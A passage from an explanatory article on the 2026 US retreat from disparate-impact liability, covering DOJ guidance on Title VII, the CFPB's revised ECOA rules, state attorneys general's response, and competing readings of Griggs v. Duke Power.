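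None of this changes Title VII. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still face disparate-impact claims.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has removed the "effects test", the credit equivalent of disparate impact, from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The revised rules, in force since 21 July 2026, also limit special purpose credit programmes, through which lenders can offer credit designed for disadvantaged groups. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may disagree with the bureau's reading of the Act.

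The change matters most for credit cards, personal loans and much car finance. Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026).

State laws also remain in force. In September 2026 the attorneys general of 14 states, including California and New York, issued the *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate-impact liability is lawful and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress. A national employer or lender may therefore have to meet, in some states, a standard that federal agencies no longer enforce.

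### The dispute over disparate impact

Opponents of disparate-impact liability argue that it pushes employers towards the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The Office of Legal Counsel says that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, so an employer that fears lawsuits has a reason to balance its workforce by race. Defending a test is also expensive. The 1978 guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one kind of validation study.

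On credit, the CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the language about effects found in other laws (quoted in Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*).

Supporters reply that the law forbids only unjustified impact. Burrows (2026) argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the law makes employers check whether a test measures what the job requires. In 2021, when Burrows chaired the EEOC, the agency obtained relief for women whom a trucking company had rejected because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done such work successfully. The state attorneys general add that examining effects can reveal intentional discrimination that would otherwise stay hidden. On credit, the National Consumer Law Center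 objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the new rule reverses 50 years of consistent practice by Congress, courts and regulators.

A strict ratio test would penalize the perfect selector in the five-score example, as opponents fear, but the selector would easily pass the second step, as supporters would expect. Much therefore depends on how strong an employer's evidence of job-relatedness has to be.

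The two sides explain *Griggs* differently. The Office of Legal Counsel stresses that Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect, both signs that it may have discriminated on purpose. Burrows stresses that the company's requirements were unrelated to ability to do the job. An employer that used the same test without that history, and without evidence that the test predicted performance, would probably win under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading and lose under Burrows's.
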